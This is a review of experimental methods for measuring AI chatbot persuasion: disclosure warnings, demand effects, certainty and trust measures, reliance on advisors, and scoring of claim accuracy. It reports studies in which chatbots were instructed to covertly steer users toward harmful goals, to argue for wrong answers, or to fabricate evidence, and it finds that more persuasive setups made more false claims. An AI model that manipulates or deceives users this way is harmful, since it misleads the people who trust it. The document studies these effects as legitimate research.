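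The wording of the disclosures is a more likely explanation. Participants in the Overt arm learned that the AI's aim was to persuade them, which is not in itself a reason to distrust what it says. The other two teams gave people such a reason, either by warning of biased information or by showing them that the chatbot was hiding its goal. Naming the AI's side made little difference. The reduction was 3.5 points with the side named and 3.2 without, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = .86). This explanation is a guess until someone tests the parts of a warning separately, because the card disclosed the aim, the method and the secrecy together, and nobody can tell which of them caused the effect.

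The 48% figure may also understate how well the warnings worked. The AI in those studies usually argued against a person's first answer, so some of the change it appeared to cause was regression to the mean, which no warning can prevent. The unwarned groups moved by an average of 8.4 points. If 2 of those points were regression, the other 6.4 were persuasion, and a warning that removed 4 points would have removed 63% of the persuasion.

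### Real resistance or a different kind of pleasing

A smaller change after disclosure could mean that people argued with the AI in their heads and kept their old view. It could also be a demand effect in reverse. People who have just read a warning about manipulation may report less change than actually took place, because they think the researchers want them to resist or because they don't want to look gullible.

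Here are four invented accounts of the same result, a 12-point rise without disclosure and a 6-point rise with it.

| Account | Real change without disclosure | Added to please | Real change with disclosure | Added to please |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real resistance | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Reversed demand | 12 | 0 | 12 | −6 |
| Some of each | 12 | 0 | 9 | −3 |
| Politeness that stops | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

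On the account in the bottom row, unwarned participants go along with a friendly chatbot out of politeness, and the disclosure makes them stop. This account is the most troubling for the field because, if it is right, the usual measurement, taken without disclosure, is twice the true effect.

The transcripts give some evidence of what participants really think, because participants write their messages before they give the final rating. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr searched for phrases such as "not convinced" and "I doubt", and found at least one in 15.5% of the conversations that followed the full card and 7.1% of those with no disclosure. Participants who saw the card also reported more arguing in their heads, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. Both results are evidence that the resistance was real.

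But the open objectors are too few to explain the result. They make up an extra 8.4% of participants, and their ratings would have had to be about 80 points lower each to produce the average reduction of 6.8 points. Most of the reduction must have come from people who objected silently, objected in words the search missed, or gave a lower rating without objecting at all.

Orchinik and Rand also found that the warning did not significantly lower participants' general trust in AI. Participants eager to look suspicious would probably have said that they trusted AI less.

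The direction of these results also counts against the simplest demand explanation. If people move toward the AI's side to please someone, then announcing that side should make them move further, but the estimate went the other way in all five comparisons. The weakness in this argument is that the disclosures described the chatbot's aim, whereas Mummolo and Peterson described the researchers' aim. Participants can easily believe that the chatbot is meant to persuade them and that the researchers hope it fails.

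### When people think the AI is a person

Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The experiments led some participants to believe they were chatting with an AI and others to believe they were chatting with another participant. A language model wrote all the replies, and argued against whatever opinion the participant had first given.

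People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed by its programming. Goel suggests instead that ChatGPT may persuade people because they see it as unusually trustworthy.

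Tomaino's result is consistent with the disclosure experiment. The full card made people argue more and made the AI less persuasive, while believing they faced a machine had the opposite effects. The result is also compatible with the failure of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label, because that label didn't change people's beliefs about their partner.

This is harder to reconcile with an experiment that Costello and colleagues cite, in which conspiracy beliefs fell by similar amounts whether people thought they were talking with an AI or a human expert. Perhaps people argue with a fellow survey taker but not with an expert. The topics also differed, so this is only one possible explanation for the different results.

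A demand effect could also produce Tomaino's pattern. Participants who know that their partner is an AI may guess that the study is about AI persuasion and play along by arguing less, while those who think they are facing another person may treat the chat as a debate and refuse to concede. Chat messages are therefore useful evidence, but they don't settle whether participants sincerely changed their minds.

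### Making it harder to please

The usual remedies work on different steps of the demand effect.

| Remedy | Step it makes harder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A later survey that seems unrelated | Guessing the aim | Some of the real effect may have faded by then |
| Payment for correct answers | Wanting to comply | Needs a question with a known answer |
| A behavioural outcome | Wanting to comply | Many actions cost the participant almost nothing |

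A later survey can test whether participants reported their real views only if they don't connect it with the conversation. In the 2024 conspiracy study, Costello and colleagues surveyed participants again after 10 days and two months, and found no significant change from their ratings right after the chat. In *Just the Facts*, they take this as a sign that the original result was not a "fleeting demand artifact".

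That is reasonable but not conclusive, because the follow-ups repeated the same questions. Anyone who guessed the aim of the original study could guess it again. But participants who faked a change would have had to keep it up for two months, and Jordan and colleagues found that many people can't correctly say whether their answer has changed since earlier in the same survey. A stricter test would hide the question among other topics in a survey that appears to come from someone else. Velez and colleagues made the aim harder to guess by including the arguments in everyday chatbot use.

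Payment gives people a reason to be honest. Mummolo and Peterson cite a study in which small bonuses cut the gap between the two US parties' factual beliefs by half, so people do change their answers when accuracy pays. But the usual payment formulas barely punish small distortions. Suppose Nadia says how likely it is that a 20 mph limit reduces deaths, and the researchers pay her

$1 × (1 − (stated probability − truth)²)

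where truth is 1 if the statement is correct and 0 if it isn't. On average, misreporting costs her $1 times the square of the distance between her real and stated probabilities. If she believes 0.60 and says 0.70, she loses one cent. The bonus would have to be $25 before a 10-point distortion cost her 25 cents.

Paying participants for correct answers can also give them a new reason to misreport their beliefs. The researchers decide which answers count as correct, so someone who still thinks NASA faked the moon landings may call the theory false to collect the money. Most of the political questions in this field, such as whether towns should lower their speed limits, have no correct answer, so researchers can't use this method for them.

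Measuring behaviour doesn't require a question with a correct answer. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* found that chatbots shifted preferences between US presidential candidates by about 3 points out of 100, but a referee pointed out that the study had not measured real behaviour such as turnout or donations. Behaviour may be a better guide to sincerity than stated opinions, depending on what participants give up. In Orchinik and Rand's study, participants chose which of two organisations received real money, but they gave up none of their own. A donation from Nadia's own pay would be harder to explain as politeness, but this measure would miss any sincere change of mind too small for her to spend money on.

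None of these remedies prevents the last step, in which participants work out which answer would please the researchers, because after a one-sided conversation anyone can see which way to move the slider. Researchers can measure how much this matters by encouraging participants to give higher or lower answers, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth did. A 2026 review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough, and that this way of bounding the effect works well where doubts remain.

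The same method could separate resistance from reversed demand. Researchers would give everyone the same warning about the AI, then tell a random half of participants that they expect the warning to work and the other half that they expect it to fail. The two halves should give different ratings if people are answering to please the researchers, but similar ratings if they are resisting the AI.

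## Certainty in the belief and trust in the AI

Suppose Nadia's second rating of 50 is sincere. She may have weighed the arguments about the 20 mph limit and found them evenly balanced, or she may not know what to think. If she doesn't know, she will probably be easier to persuade the next time someone brings up speed limits. Her rating is 50 either way, so researchers have to ask how sure she is to tell these cases apart.

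They usually call this "confidence", but they also use that word for several other things. The table gives each of these things a separate name, a question to measure it, and a made-up example of a person who scores high on it and low on something else.

| Measure | Question | High on this, low on another |
|---|---|---|
| Belief rating | "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that a 20 mph limit reduces deaths?" | Ana answers 90 because her friends do, but rates her certainty at 15. |
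| Certainty | "How sure are you of the rating you just gave, from 0 to 100?" | Ben, a traffic engineer, is 95 sure of his belief rating, which is 5. |
| Stated trust in the AI | "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT." (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) | Carla answers 6, but keeps her own answer whenever the AI disagrees with her. |
| Reliance | "The AI recommends 20. Which limit do you choose now?" (Researchers count how often people adopt the AI's answer.) | Dev adopts the AI's answer nine times out of ten, but rates his trust in AI at 2. |
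| Confidence the AI expresses | "How sure did the AI sound, from 1 to 7?" | Eve gives the AI 7 for sounding sure and 1 for trust. |

A question worded in terms of confidence can be a measure of belief. When Costello and colleagues ask people how confident they are that a conspiracy theory is true, for example, the answer is a belief rating. Its distance from 50 also reflects some certainty, but the same isn't true of ratings of agreement with a policy, because a committed centrist may choose 50 and be completely sure of it.

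### A second slider

The simplest way to record certainty is to ask about it separately from the belief. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 US adults to rate how true eight statements were, from 0 to 100, and to use a second slider to show how confident they were in each rating. Participants then asked an AI for advice on a topic related to one of the statements. The researchers had instructed the AI to steer them toward a harmful goal without revealing it, for example by nudging someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. After the AI's third reply, about half the participants began to see labels pointing out manipulative tactics in its messages.

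| | Ordinary chat (250 people) | Chat with labels (238 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief rating, toward the AI's goal | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Rise in certainty | 11.2 points | 10.7 points |

The labels reduced belief change by 78% but made no detectable difference to certainty (p = .658). People who had largely resisted the AI gained about as much certainty as people it had persuaded. If Smith and colleagues had measured only certainty, they would have detected no effect of the labels.

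Some of the rise in certainty is probably regression to the mean, because participants chose from topics on which their ratings had been among the lowest. Spending several minutes on a topic may also make people more certain, whichever way they lean. Without a group that chatted about something unrelated, researchers can't separate these explanations. Neither explains the 12-point gap in belief, because both groups chose their topics the same way.

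Average certainty also doesn't show which side people became surer of. If one person becomes 20 points surer that the AI is right and another becomes 20 points surer that it is wrong, average certainty rises by 20 points, just as it would if both had become surer that the AI is right.

### Giving certainty a direction

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, combine direction and certainty in one number. Their participants choose between two answers and rate their confidence in the choice from 0 to 100. The researchers put a plus sign in front of the confidence if the participant chose the answer the AI argues for, and a minus sign if the participant chose the other one. They then calculate

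confidence change = (signed confidence after − signed confidence before) / 2

Here are three invented people who all start with answer A and talk with an AI that argues for B.

| | Before | After | Calculation | Confidence change | Switched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar switches | A, 60 | B, 40 | (40 − (−60)) / 2 | 50 points | Yes |
| Priya only wavers | A, 80 | A, 20 | (−20 − (−80)) / 2 | 30 points | No |
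| Tom barely switches | A, 10 | B, 10 | (10 − (−10)) / 2 | 10 points | Yes |

Priya moved three times as far as Tom, but only Tom adds to the share of people who switched.

Dividing by 2 makes the result comparable with other persuasion studies, because the signed scale is 200 points wide and most belief scales are 100. On a scale from 0 (certain of A) to 100 (certain of B), Omar went from 20 to 70, the same 50 points. This conversion assumes that zero confidence means being exactly undecided, but some participants may see it differently. Someone guessing between two options has a 50% chance of being right and might reasonably set the slider to 50, which the researchers would read as moderately sure.

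How far people can move also depends on whether the AI disagrees with them. If someone holds an answer with 90% confidence, the AI can move them by up to 95 points by arguing against it, but only 5 by supporting it. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, the average change in the early conversations was 53 points when the AI disagreed with the participant and −8 points when it agreed. The AI always disagreed on the question that mattered most to their results, which they give as one reason their effects were several times larger than the 5 to 15 points typical of other studies.

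### How sure the AI sounds

The AI's expressed confidence is easier to study than a participant's, because researchers can write it into the text. For *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) prepared several versions of a short AI response to each of 240 statements, half of them factual claims and half opinions from Reddit. Low-confidence versions included hedges such as "I'm not sure", high-confidence versions included words such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence versions had neither. Each confidence level had one version with little detail and one with at least two sources, two facts and two statistics.

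The 304 participants each rated 24 statements from 0 to 100, read one version of the AI's response, and rated the statement again. The slider had no position at 50. The researchers calculated

belief shift = a × (second rating − first rating)

where a is 1 if the AI supported the statement and −1 if it opposed it. They also sorted every pair of ratings into five categories. The example ratings below are invented and assume that the AI supports the statement.

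| Category | What the participant does | Example | Belief shift | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | Crosses to the AI's side | 35 → 60 | 25 | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement | Starts on the AI's side and moves further | 60 → 75 | 15 | 28.7% |
| Weakening | Stays on the other side but moves closer | 20 → 35 | 15 | 9.0% |
| Unchanged | Gives the same rating | 35 → 35 | 0 | 22.1% |
| Deviation | Moves away from the AI's side | 60 → 55 | −5 | 19.3% |

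Reinforcement and weakening together make up 38% of the responses, and a study that counted only changes of side would have missed them. But the categories don't show how far people moved, and neither does any count of people who cross the midpoint.

In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, 19.3% of responses moved away from the AI's side, partly because some participants misread which side that was. When asked which side the AI had taken, participants gave the wrong answer 9.8% of the time. Sorting the responses by the side participants thought the AI was on reduced the share that moved away to 12.2%. Some of the remainder may be imprecise clicking, since a move of a single point counts. Asking which side the AI took adds one question to a survey and helps researchers distinguish misunderstanding from resistance.

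Here is how the AI's tone affected the ratings.

| Tone | Average belief shift | Responses that moved away from the AI's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 22.7% |
| Neutral | 15.6 points | 17.6% |
| Assertive | 13.2 points | 17.5% |

Both the neutral and the assertive tone produced a significantly larger shift than hedging, but only the neutral tone made people significantly more likely to change sides. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overconfident language discourages people from reversing their view. Their test doesn't establish this, because they compared each tone with hedging, not the two tones with each other. One tone can differ significantly from hedging while the other doesn't, even if the two work equally well.

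More detail had clearer effects, increasing the shift by an estimated 3.7 points and making people more likely to change sides. The AI's answers on the factual claims were always correct, so this experiment can't show whether an assertive tone makes people more likely to accept an error.

### Following an advisor with a track record

Most persuasion studies give participants one conversation with an AI they know nothing about. Jones and colleagues studied what happens after people have seen the AI succeed or fail. They wrote 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. Participants answered all 30 and typically got about half right. They then discussed five questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again.

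The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. It agreed with the participant in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Reliance is the share of participants who adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

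The first four conversations are a poor measure of reliance because an advisor that is always right always argues for true answers, which may be easier to defend.

In the first of four experiments, participants saw the correct answer on screen after every conversation (feedback), and in the second they never did. The third experiment assigned feedback at random and gave some people a one-line hint with the AI's answer instead of a conversation. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5. In the fourth, some advisors were other participants and the rest were GPT-5.

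Each result in this table gives the share of people who switched to the advisor's answer on the last question, followed by the average confidence change in points. The hints are left out.

| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | People | Average confidence beforehand | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Yes | 123 | 21% | 95%, 48 | 80%, 30 | 61%, 19 |
| 2, AI | No | 128 | 23% | 90%, 46 | 88%, 43 | 89%, 45 |
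| 3, AI | Yes | 106 | 95% | 67%, 61 | – | 21%, 24 |
| 3, AI | No | 97 | 95% | 38%, 35 | – | 48%, 42 |
| 4, AI | Yes | 140 | 90% | 90%, 82 | 55%, 48 | – |
| 4, human | Yes | 123 | 90% | 51%, 44 | 45%, 42 | – |

The third experiment is the best test of feedback because feedback was assigned at random. With feedback, 67% of people followed the AI that had been right and 21% followed the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = .351). There was therefore no evidence that the AI's record affected the choices of people who never saw the correct answers.

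The last question in that experiment was one that the participant had answered correctly and was very sure about, so the AI's conflicting answer was always wrong. The 67% gave up a correct answer to follow an AI that had a perfect record until then. A good record made the AI more useful while it was right, but it also made its errors more dangerous.

Some of these people might have changed their answer without any advice. No group reconsidered the question alone, so Jones and colleagues estimate how many would have switched by chance, using

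chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

where c is the participant's first confidence as a fraction. Someone with no confidence at all would switch half the time and someone completely certain would never switch. In the first experiment, this baseline averages 40%, and in the third it is about 3%. The always-wrong AI persuaded 61% of people in one and 21% in the other, but that is roughly 20 percentage points above the baseline in both cases. The formula is an assumption about what people's confidence ratings mean. A control group that answered the questions again after an unrelated chat would have been a better guide.

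People relied heavily on the AI before they had seen how accurate it was. In the fourth experiment, when GPT-5 disagreed with people on their first question, 83% adopted its answer, compared with 50% for human advisors. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people lose it when they see mistakes. The first experiment supports this, since the share of people who followed the always-wrong AI when it disagreed with them fell from 56% on the first question to 35% on the fourth.

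The researchers also argue that trust hardly grows when the AI does well, but the evidence for this is weaker. The 83% who followed GPT-5 on the first question includes people who talked to either the always-right or the half-right version. On the last question, 90% followed the always-right version, which was not a significant rise. But the AI argued for a true answer in most of those first conversations and in only half of the last ones, which made a rise harder to find. When the researchers instead used first conversations in which the AI's answer was randomly true or false, reliance rose from 74% to 90% (p = .041). They chose this comparison afterwards, and another version of it gave p = .098. A modest gain in trust is still quite possible.

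A good record helped the human advisors much less. Their success rate was 51% with a perfect record and 45% with a mixed one. When participants rated how often the advisor was wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave humans with a perfect record 2.8, not much higher than the 2.4 they gave GPT-5 with the same record. They still said they would be less likely to follow the humans' advice. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisors, who often didn't understand the answer they had to defend, undermined a good record with poor explanations.

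Three of the experiments used psychology students at one US university, and nobody earned anything for a correct answer. People with money or health at stake might check the AI's record more carefully.

### When switching and confidence disagree

In the first experiment, Jones and colleagues compared the AI that had always been right with the one that had been right half the time. The difference was significant for confidence change (48 points against 30, p = .026), but not for switching (95% against 80%, p = .086).

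The percentages correspond to about 38 of 40 people and 35 of 44. Only 11 people kept their own answer, so the switching result depends on how those 11 divide between the groups. Confidence change also distinguishes among the 73 who switched, some hesitantly and some with complete conviction, so it was more likely to detect a difference between the groups in this experiment.

The results don't show that the AI's record affects people's confidence but not their decisions. Both measures point in the same direction, and the p-value of .086 for decisions is weak evidence of a difference, not evidence that there is none. The evidence for a change in confidence is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers planned to test both measures and so had two chances of a significant result. A standard correction for this doubles the p-value for confidence from .026 to .052.

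The fourth experiment made the same comparison with GPT-5 and people who started out much surer of their answers. It found a large difference in switching (90% against 55%, p < .001), so the first experiment was probably too small to detect the difference.

The two measures also give different results on whether conversation helps an AI benefit from a good record. In the third experiment, these shares of the people who received feedback adopted the AI's answer to the last question.

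| | Always wrong before | Always right before | Difference | Odds of switching multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 21% | 67% | 46 percentage points | About 8 |
| One-line hint | 6% | 25% | 19 percentage points | About 5 |

A good record raised switching by more than twice as many percentage points in a conversation as with a hint. The planned test compared the odds of switching, which are the number of people who switched divided by the number who didn't. These rose by fairly similar factors, and the test found no significant difference (p = .566). For confidence change, the benefit of a good record was 37 points in conversation and 18 with hints, a difference that was just significant (p = .049). Jones and colleagues treat switching as the main result and conclude that a good record works in much the same way for a bare hint as for a conversation. But someone who cares about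 how many people an AI misleads has good reason to look at the percentage points instead.

### What people say and what they do

After the conversations, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the advisor's recommendations "in a real situation". The table compares these ratings with their actual behaviour in the first two experiments.

| Advisor's record | With feedback: stated trust | With feedback: switched | Without feedback: stated trust | Without feedback: switched |
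|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 95% | 4.5 | 90% |
| Half right | 3.9 | 80% | 3.9 | 88% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 61% | 3.9 | 89% |

People who received feedback rated the always-wrong AI poorly, yet most of them had just adopted its answer. This is especially odd because an AI that is always wrong is useful when there are only two options. Once it has given four wrong answers in a row, the obvious strategy is to pick the option it argues against.

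Part of the explanation is that participants had little reason to resist the AI's arguments, since their confidence in their own answer to the last question averaged only 21%. In the third experiment, where people started out 95% confident, only 21% of them followed the AI with a bad record. The timing of the trust question may also have contributed. Participants rated their trust after learning the correct answer to the last question, so their ratings drew on evidence they didn't have when they chose.

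Without feedback, people relied on the AI almost equally whatever its record, but they estimated that the always-right AI had made fewer mistakes than the other two, with ratings of 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0 out of 7. A researcher who looked only at these ratings would conclude that participants could recognise the best advisor, although their choices suggest that they couldn't. Jones and colleagues found that ratings were usually the more sensitive measure when ratings and behaviour differed, which is a reason to collect ratings but not to use them in place of behaviour.

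A low trust rating can also have different causes. After four wrong answers with feedback, people rated the chance that the AI had made errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the chance that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers at 5.9. They had noticed the failures but couldn't tell incompetence from deception. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to use the AI for another task.

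Smith and colleagues dealt with this by asking about several kinds of trust. The table shows how much their labels lowered each rating, with the belief rating for comparison.

| Outcome | Reduction caused by the labels |
|---|---|
| The AI is ethical | 0.85 SD |
| The AI had good intentions | 0.84 SD |
| The AI is reliable | 0.78 SD |
| The AI is capable | 0.52 SD |
| Plan to act on its advice | 0.52 SD |
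| Movement in belief toward its goal | 0.50 SD |

Participants who saw the labels thought much less of the AI's morals and somewhat less of its abilities. Their plans to act on its advice changed less than their view of its intentions, and they only had to state these plans, not carry them out. Trust in the AI's intentions would therefore be a poor measure of how well the labels protected participants.

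Persuasion can also fall without much change in trust, as it did after Orchinik and Rand's warning about biased AI. People may have become more careful with one chatbot without changing their opinion of AI in general.

### Asking about trust before or after

If researchers ask about trust before the conversation, they can find out whether people who trust AI are easier to persuade. Costello and colleagues did this in three conspiracy experiments with the statement about trusting "new AI technologies like ChatGPT". They pooled the results for 2,594 people, of whom 1,697 discussed their theory with the AI and 897 had a control conversation. The persuasive effect was

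effect = 14.1 + 2.13 × (trust − average trust)

in points on the 100-point belief scale. Each step up the seven-point trust scale therefore adds about 2.1 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.2. The standard deviation of trust was 1.58 steps. For someone one standard deviation below the average, the formula gives 14.1 − 2.13 × 1.58, or 10.7 points, and for someone equally far above it about 17 points. So trust makes a difference, but the AI was still quite persuasive with people who had little of it.

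This would have been hard to show with a single experiment. In the most recent of the three, with 539 people, each step up in trust added only 1.2 points, and the data fitted "no difference" better than a difference. In one of the earlier experiments, each step added 3.0 points. The three estimates do not differ significantly (p = .317), so pooling them makes sense.

The result doesn't prove that trust itself makes people easier to persuade, because people who trust new technology may also be more willing to change their minds in general. To test whether trust has this effect, researchers have to vary how much people trust the advisor. Jones and colleagues came closer to this by randomly assigning which participants got an advisor with a reliable track record.

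Trust measured after the conversation is an outcome, like the second belief rating. Researchers can compare average trust between whole groups, as Smith and colleagues did, but they shouldn't split participants by this later answer and compare the persuasive effect in each part. Higher trust isn't necessarily good, since Costello and Pelrine's team found it after an AI had misled people about conspiracy theories.

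Suppose 100 people talk with an AI that argues for the 20 mph limit and 100 others talk with an AI about cats. Everyone trusts AI equally beforehand. Half of each group are open-minded about speed limits and would raise their rating by 20 points if they heard the arguments, while the other half wouldn't change theirs. Afterwards, the people the AI persuaded are impressed and report high trust, and those it failed to persuade report low trust. In the cats group, trust depends on whether people enjoyed the chat, which half of them did.

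| Trust reported afterwards | Persuading AI | Control conversation | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 people, average rise of 20 | 50 people, average rise of 0 | 20 points |
| Low | 50 people, average rise of 0 | 50 people, average rise of 0 | 0 points |
| Everyone | 100 people, average rise of 10 | 100 people, average rise of 0 | 10 points |

Everyone began with the same trust in the AI, and their trust then rose or fell depending on whether it persuaded them. This makes it look as though the AI can persuade only people who trust it. Random assignment made the full groups comparable, but the top row compares 50 open-minded people with a mixture of open-minded and stubborn ones. Adjusting for the first belief rating wouldn't help, because open-minded and stubborn people may have given the same first rating.

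The same problem affects other traits. Costello and colleagues looked at whether the AI persuaded open-minded people more. They used a questionnaire that participants in an earlier experiment had filled in about 12 days after their conversation. The persuasive effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation of open-mindedness. They note that people who had changed their minds might have described themselves as more open-minded because of it, but consider this less likely because average open-mindedness was almost the same in the treatment and control groups.

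That check can miss the problem. In the invented example, both groups report the same average trust, with 50 people high and 50 low in each, but the split still gives the wrong answer. The conversation raised trust in some people and lowered it in others, so the average stayed the same. Asking about trust before the conversation avoids the problem, although the question could itself put people on their guard.

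## Scoring the accuracy of what the AI says

Nadia may trust the AI even if it doesn't deserve it, so researchers measure claim accuracy, which is how true the AI's factual statements are. A large study can produce hundreds of thousands of these statements, too many for people to check, so researchers usually have a second AI model do most of the checking.

### Scoring one message

Suppose the AI sends Nadia this message about Dunmere, an invented town:

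> Serious crashes in Dunmere fell by 40% in the year after it brought in a 20 mph limit. Twelve neighbouring towns have now copied it, and the average car journey takes only 30 seconds longer. Streets should belong to people, not cars.

A model first extracts every checkable claim and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "copied it" becomes "copied Dunmere's 20 mph limit". The model drops the last sentence because it is an opinion. A model with web access then looks up evidence on each claim and scores the claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers count every claim that scores above a set threshold, here 50, as accurate.

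| Claim | What the evidence shows | Score | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes fell by 40% | They fell from 10 to 6 | 100 | Yes |
| Twelve neighbouring towns copied the limit | Nine did | 40 | No |
| Car journeys take 30 seconds longer | They take about 40 seconds longer | 70 | Yes |

The average score is 70, and two of the three claims (67%) count as accurate.

Both figures miss the worst problems with the message. Crashes also fell by 40% in similar towns that kept their old limit, so the first claim is true but misleading. The AI also left out that Dunmere's buses now take four minutes longer, which Nadia would want to know because she takes a bus to work. This method can't detect that omission because it scores only what the AI says. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes David Rand, a senior author of the two large studies described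 below, who warns that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

A stricter checker might give the crash claim 30 instead of 100 because the claim is misleading. The average would then drop to 47 and the share of accurate claims to 33%, although the facts are the same. Researchers therefore need to tell the checker whether to score the literal truth of a claim or the impression it gives.

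It can also be hard to separate facts from opinions. In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one of those two studies, a referee asked how to treat a claim that Donald Trump managed the COVID response effectively. The claim could be a fact to check or a judgement that no evidence can settle.

### The largest set of scored claims

In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues scored the accuracy of 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations. GPT-4o extracted the claims and was told to keep details such as the place and period and to skip common knowledge. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100 and cited its sources. The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50.

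Changes that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling GPT-4.5 to argue from information instead of using another strategy | +5.0 | −10 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of several replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
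| Training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 | +4.9 |

The training in the bottom row improved accuracy without a detectable change in persuasion, so improving one doesn't always reduce the other. Grok-3 is another exception to the pattern. It was the least accurate of the four models in the third experiment, with 69% of its claims rated accurate, but two of the other models were more persuasive.

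### False claims or just more claims?

AISI points out that these results don't show false claims to be more persuasive than true ones. Persuasive models may instead make more claims of every kind, and AISI suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts as it adds more information.

To compare these explanations, it helps to count false claims as well as calculate their share:

false claims per conversation = number of claims × (1 − share accurate)

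A conversation with 20 claims at 90% accuracy contains 2 false claims on average, while one with 8 claims at 95% accuracy contains 0.4. The first has five times as many false claims, although the accuracy rates differ by only 5 percentage points. The share and the number of false claims can also rank conversations differently. If the second conversation were 80% accurate, it would have a larger share of false claims than the first but a smaller number, 1.6.

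The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to argue from information, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. If the counts were exactly 25 and 10, the information instruction raised false claims from about 2 to 9.5 per conversation and true claims from about 8 to 15.5, so the extra persuasion could have come from either.

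Hackenburg and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing the many combinations of model, instructions and training in their experiments. For each combination, they related the average change in attitude to the number of claims:

average change = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

An extra accurate claim adds b to the predicted change, and an extra inaccurate one adds b + c.

| Experiment | Extra accurate claim (points) | Extra inaccurate claim (points) |
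|---|---|---|
| 1, first conversation | +1.21 | −2.24 |
| 1, second conversation | +0.43 | +0.23 |
| 2 | +0.49 | +0.14 |
| 3 | +0.31 | +0.01 |

In every row, accurate claims are associated with more persuasion than inaccurate ones. The difference is statistically significant in the first conversation of experiment 1 and in experiment 3. Nobody randomly assigned which claims were accurate, so these results don't prove that accuracy increases persuasion. The first row includes some very small models that made many false claims and may have been unpersuasive for other reasons, such as clumsy writing.

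Grok-3's results also suggest that making many more inaccurate claims adds little persuasion. Telling it to argue from information added about 22 claims per conversation and lowered the share rated accurate by 28 percentage points. Across the instructions in the study, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, so 22 more should have added almost 7 points, but they added only 2.8. The false claims may have contributed nothing, or people may stop absorbing claims after the first dozen or so.

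In a more direct test, one model, Llama 3.1 405B, received an instruction to make up evidence whenever that would persuade better than the truth. Compared with the ordinary information instruction, this lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.5 percentage points. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, with an interval from a fall of 1.7 to a rise of 0.3.

That is only weak evidence that lying doesn't help, because the instruction barely changed accuracy. In a conversation with 20 claims, a difference of 2.5 percentage points amounts to half a false claim. The model was told to invent evidence, yet 73% of its claims scored above 50. It may have rarely invented anything, or the checker may have passed plausible-sounding inventions.

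On balance, the false claims look more like a by-product of dense argument than the reason it persuades people. A stronger test would randomly vary the number of false claims, as another referee suggested for the voter study, and keep the total number of claims fixed. Instructing a model to use only accurate claims comes close to this, but may also change how many claims the model makes.

These errors reach people even if they are a by-product. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. In these, the AI made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

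### Accuracy by political side

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of two leading candidates in national elections in the US, Canada and Poland. They scored the accuracy of whole messages instead of separate claims. For the US election, they checked the messages using a model with live web access from Perplexity, an AI search company.

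In all three countries, messages supporting the candidate on the right were less accurate. With the standard instructions, accuracy scores were 22.5 points lower for messages supporting Donald Trump than for those supporting Kamala Harris, 6.3 lower for Karol Nawrocki than for Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland, and about 2 lower for Pierre Poilievre than for Mark Carney in Canada. In a separate experiment on legalising psychedelics in Massachusetts, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two sides.

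Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in models' knowledge, even when the models are told to be truthful. The US accuracy gap also depends on which messages researchers count. Lin and colleagues' regression implies a gap of about 35 points in the AI's first message and about 9 in its fourth, mainly because the pro-Trump AI became more accurate as the conversation went on.

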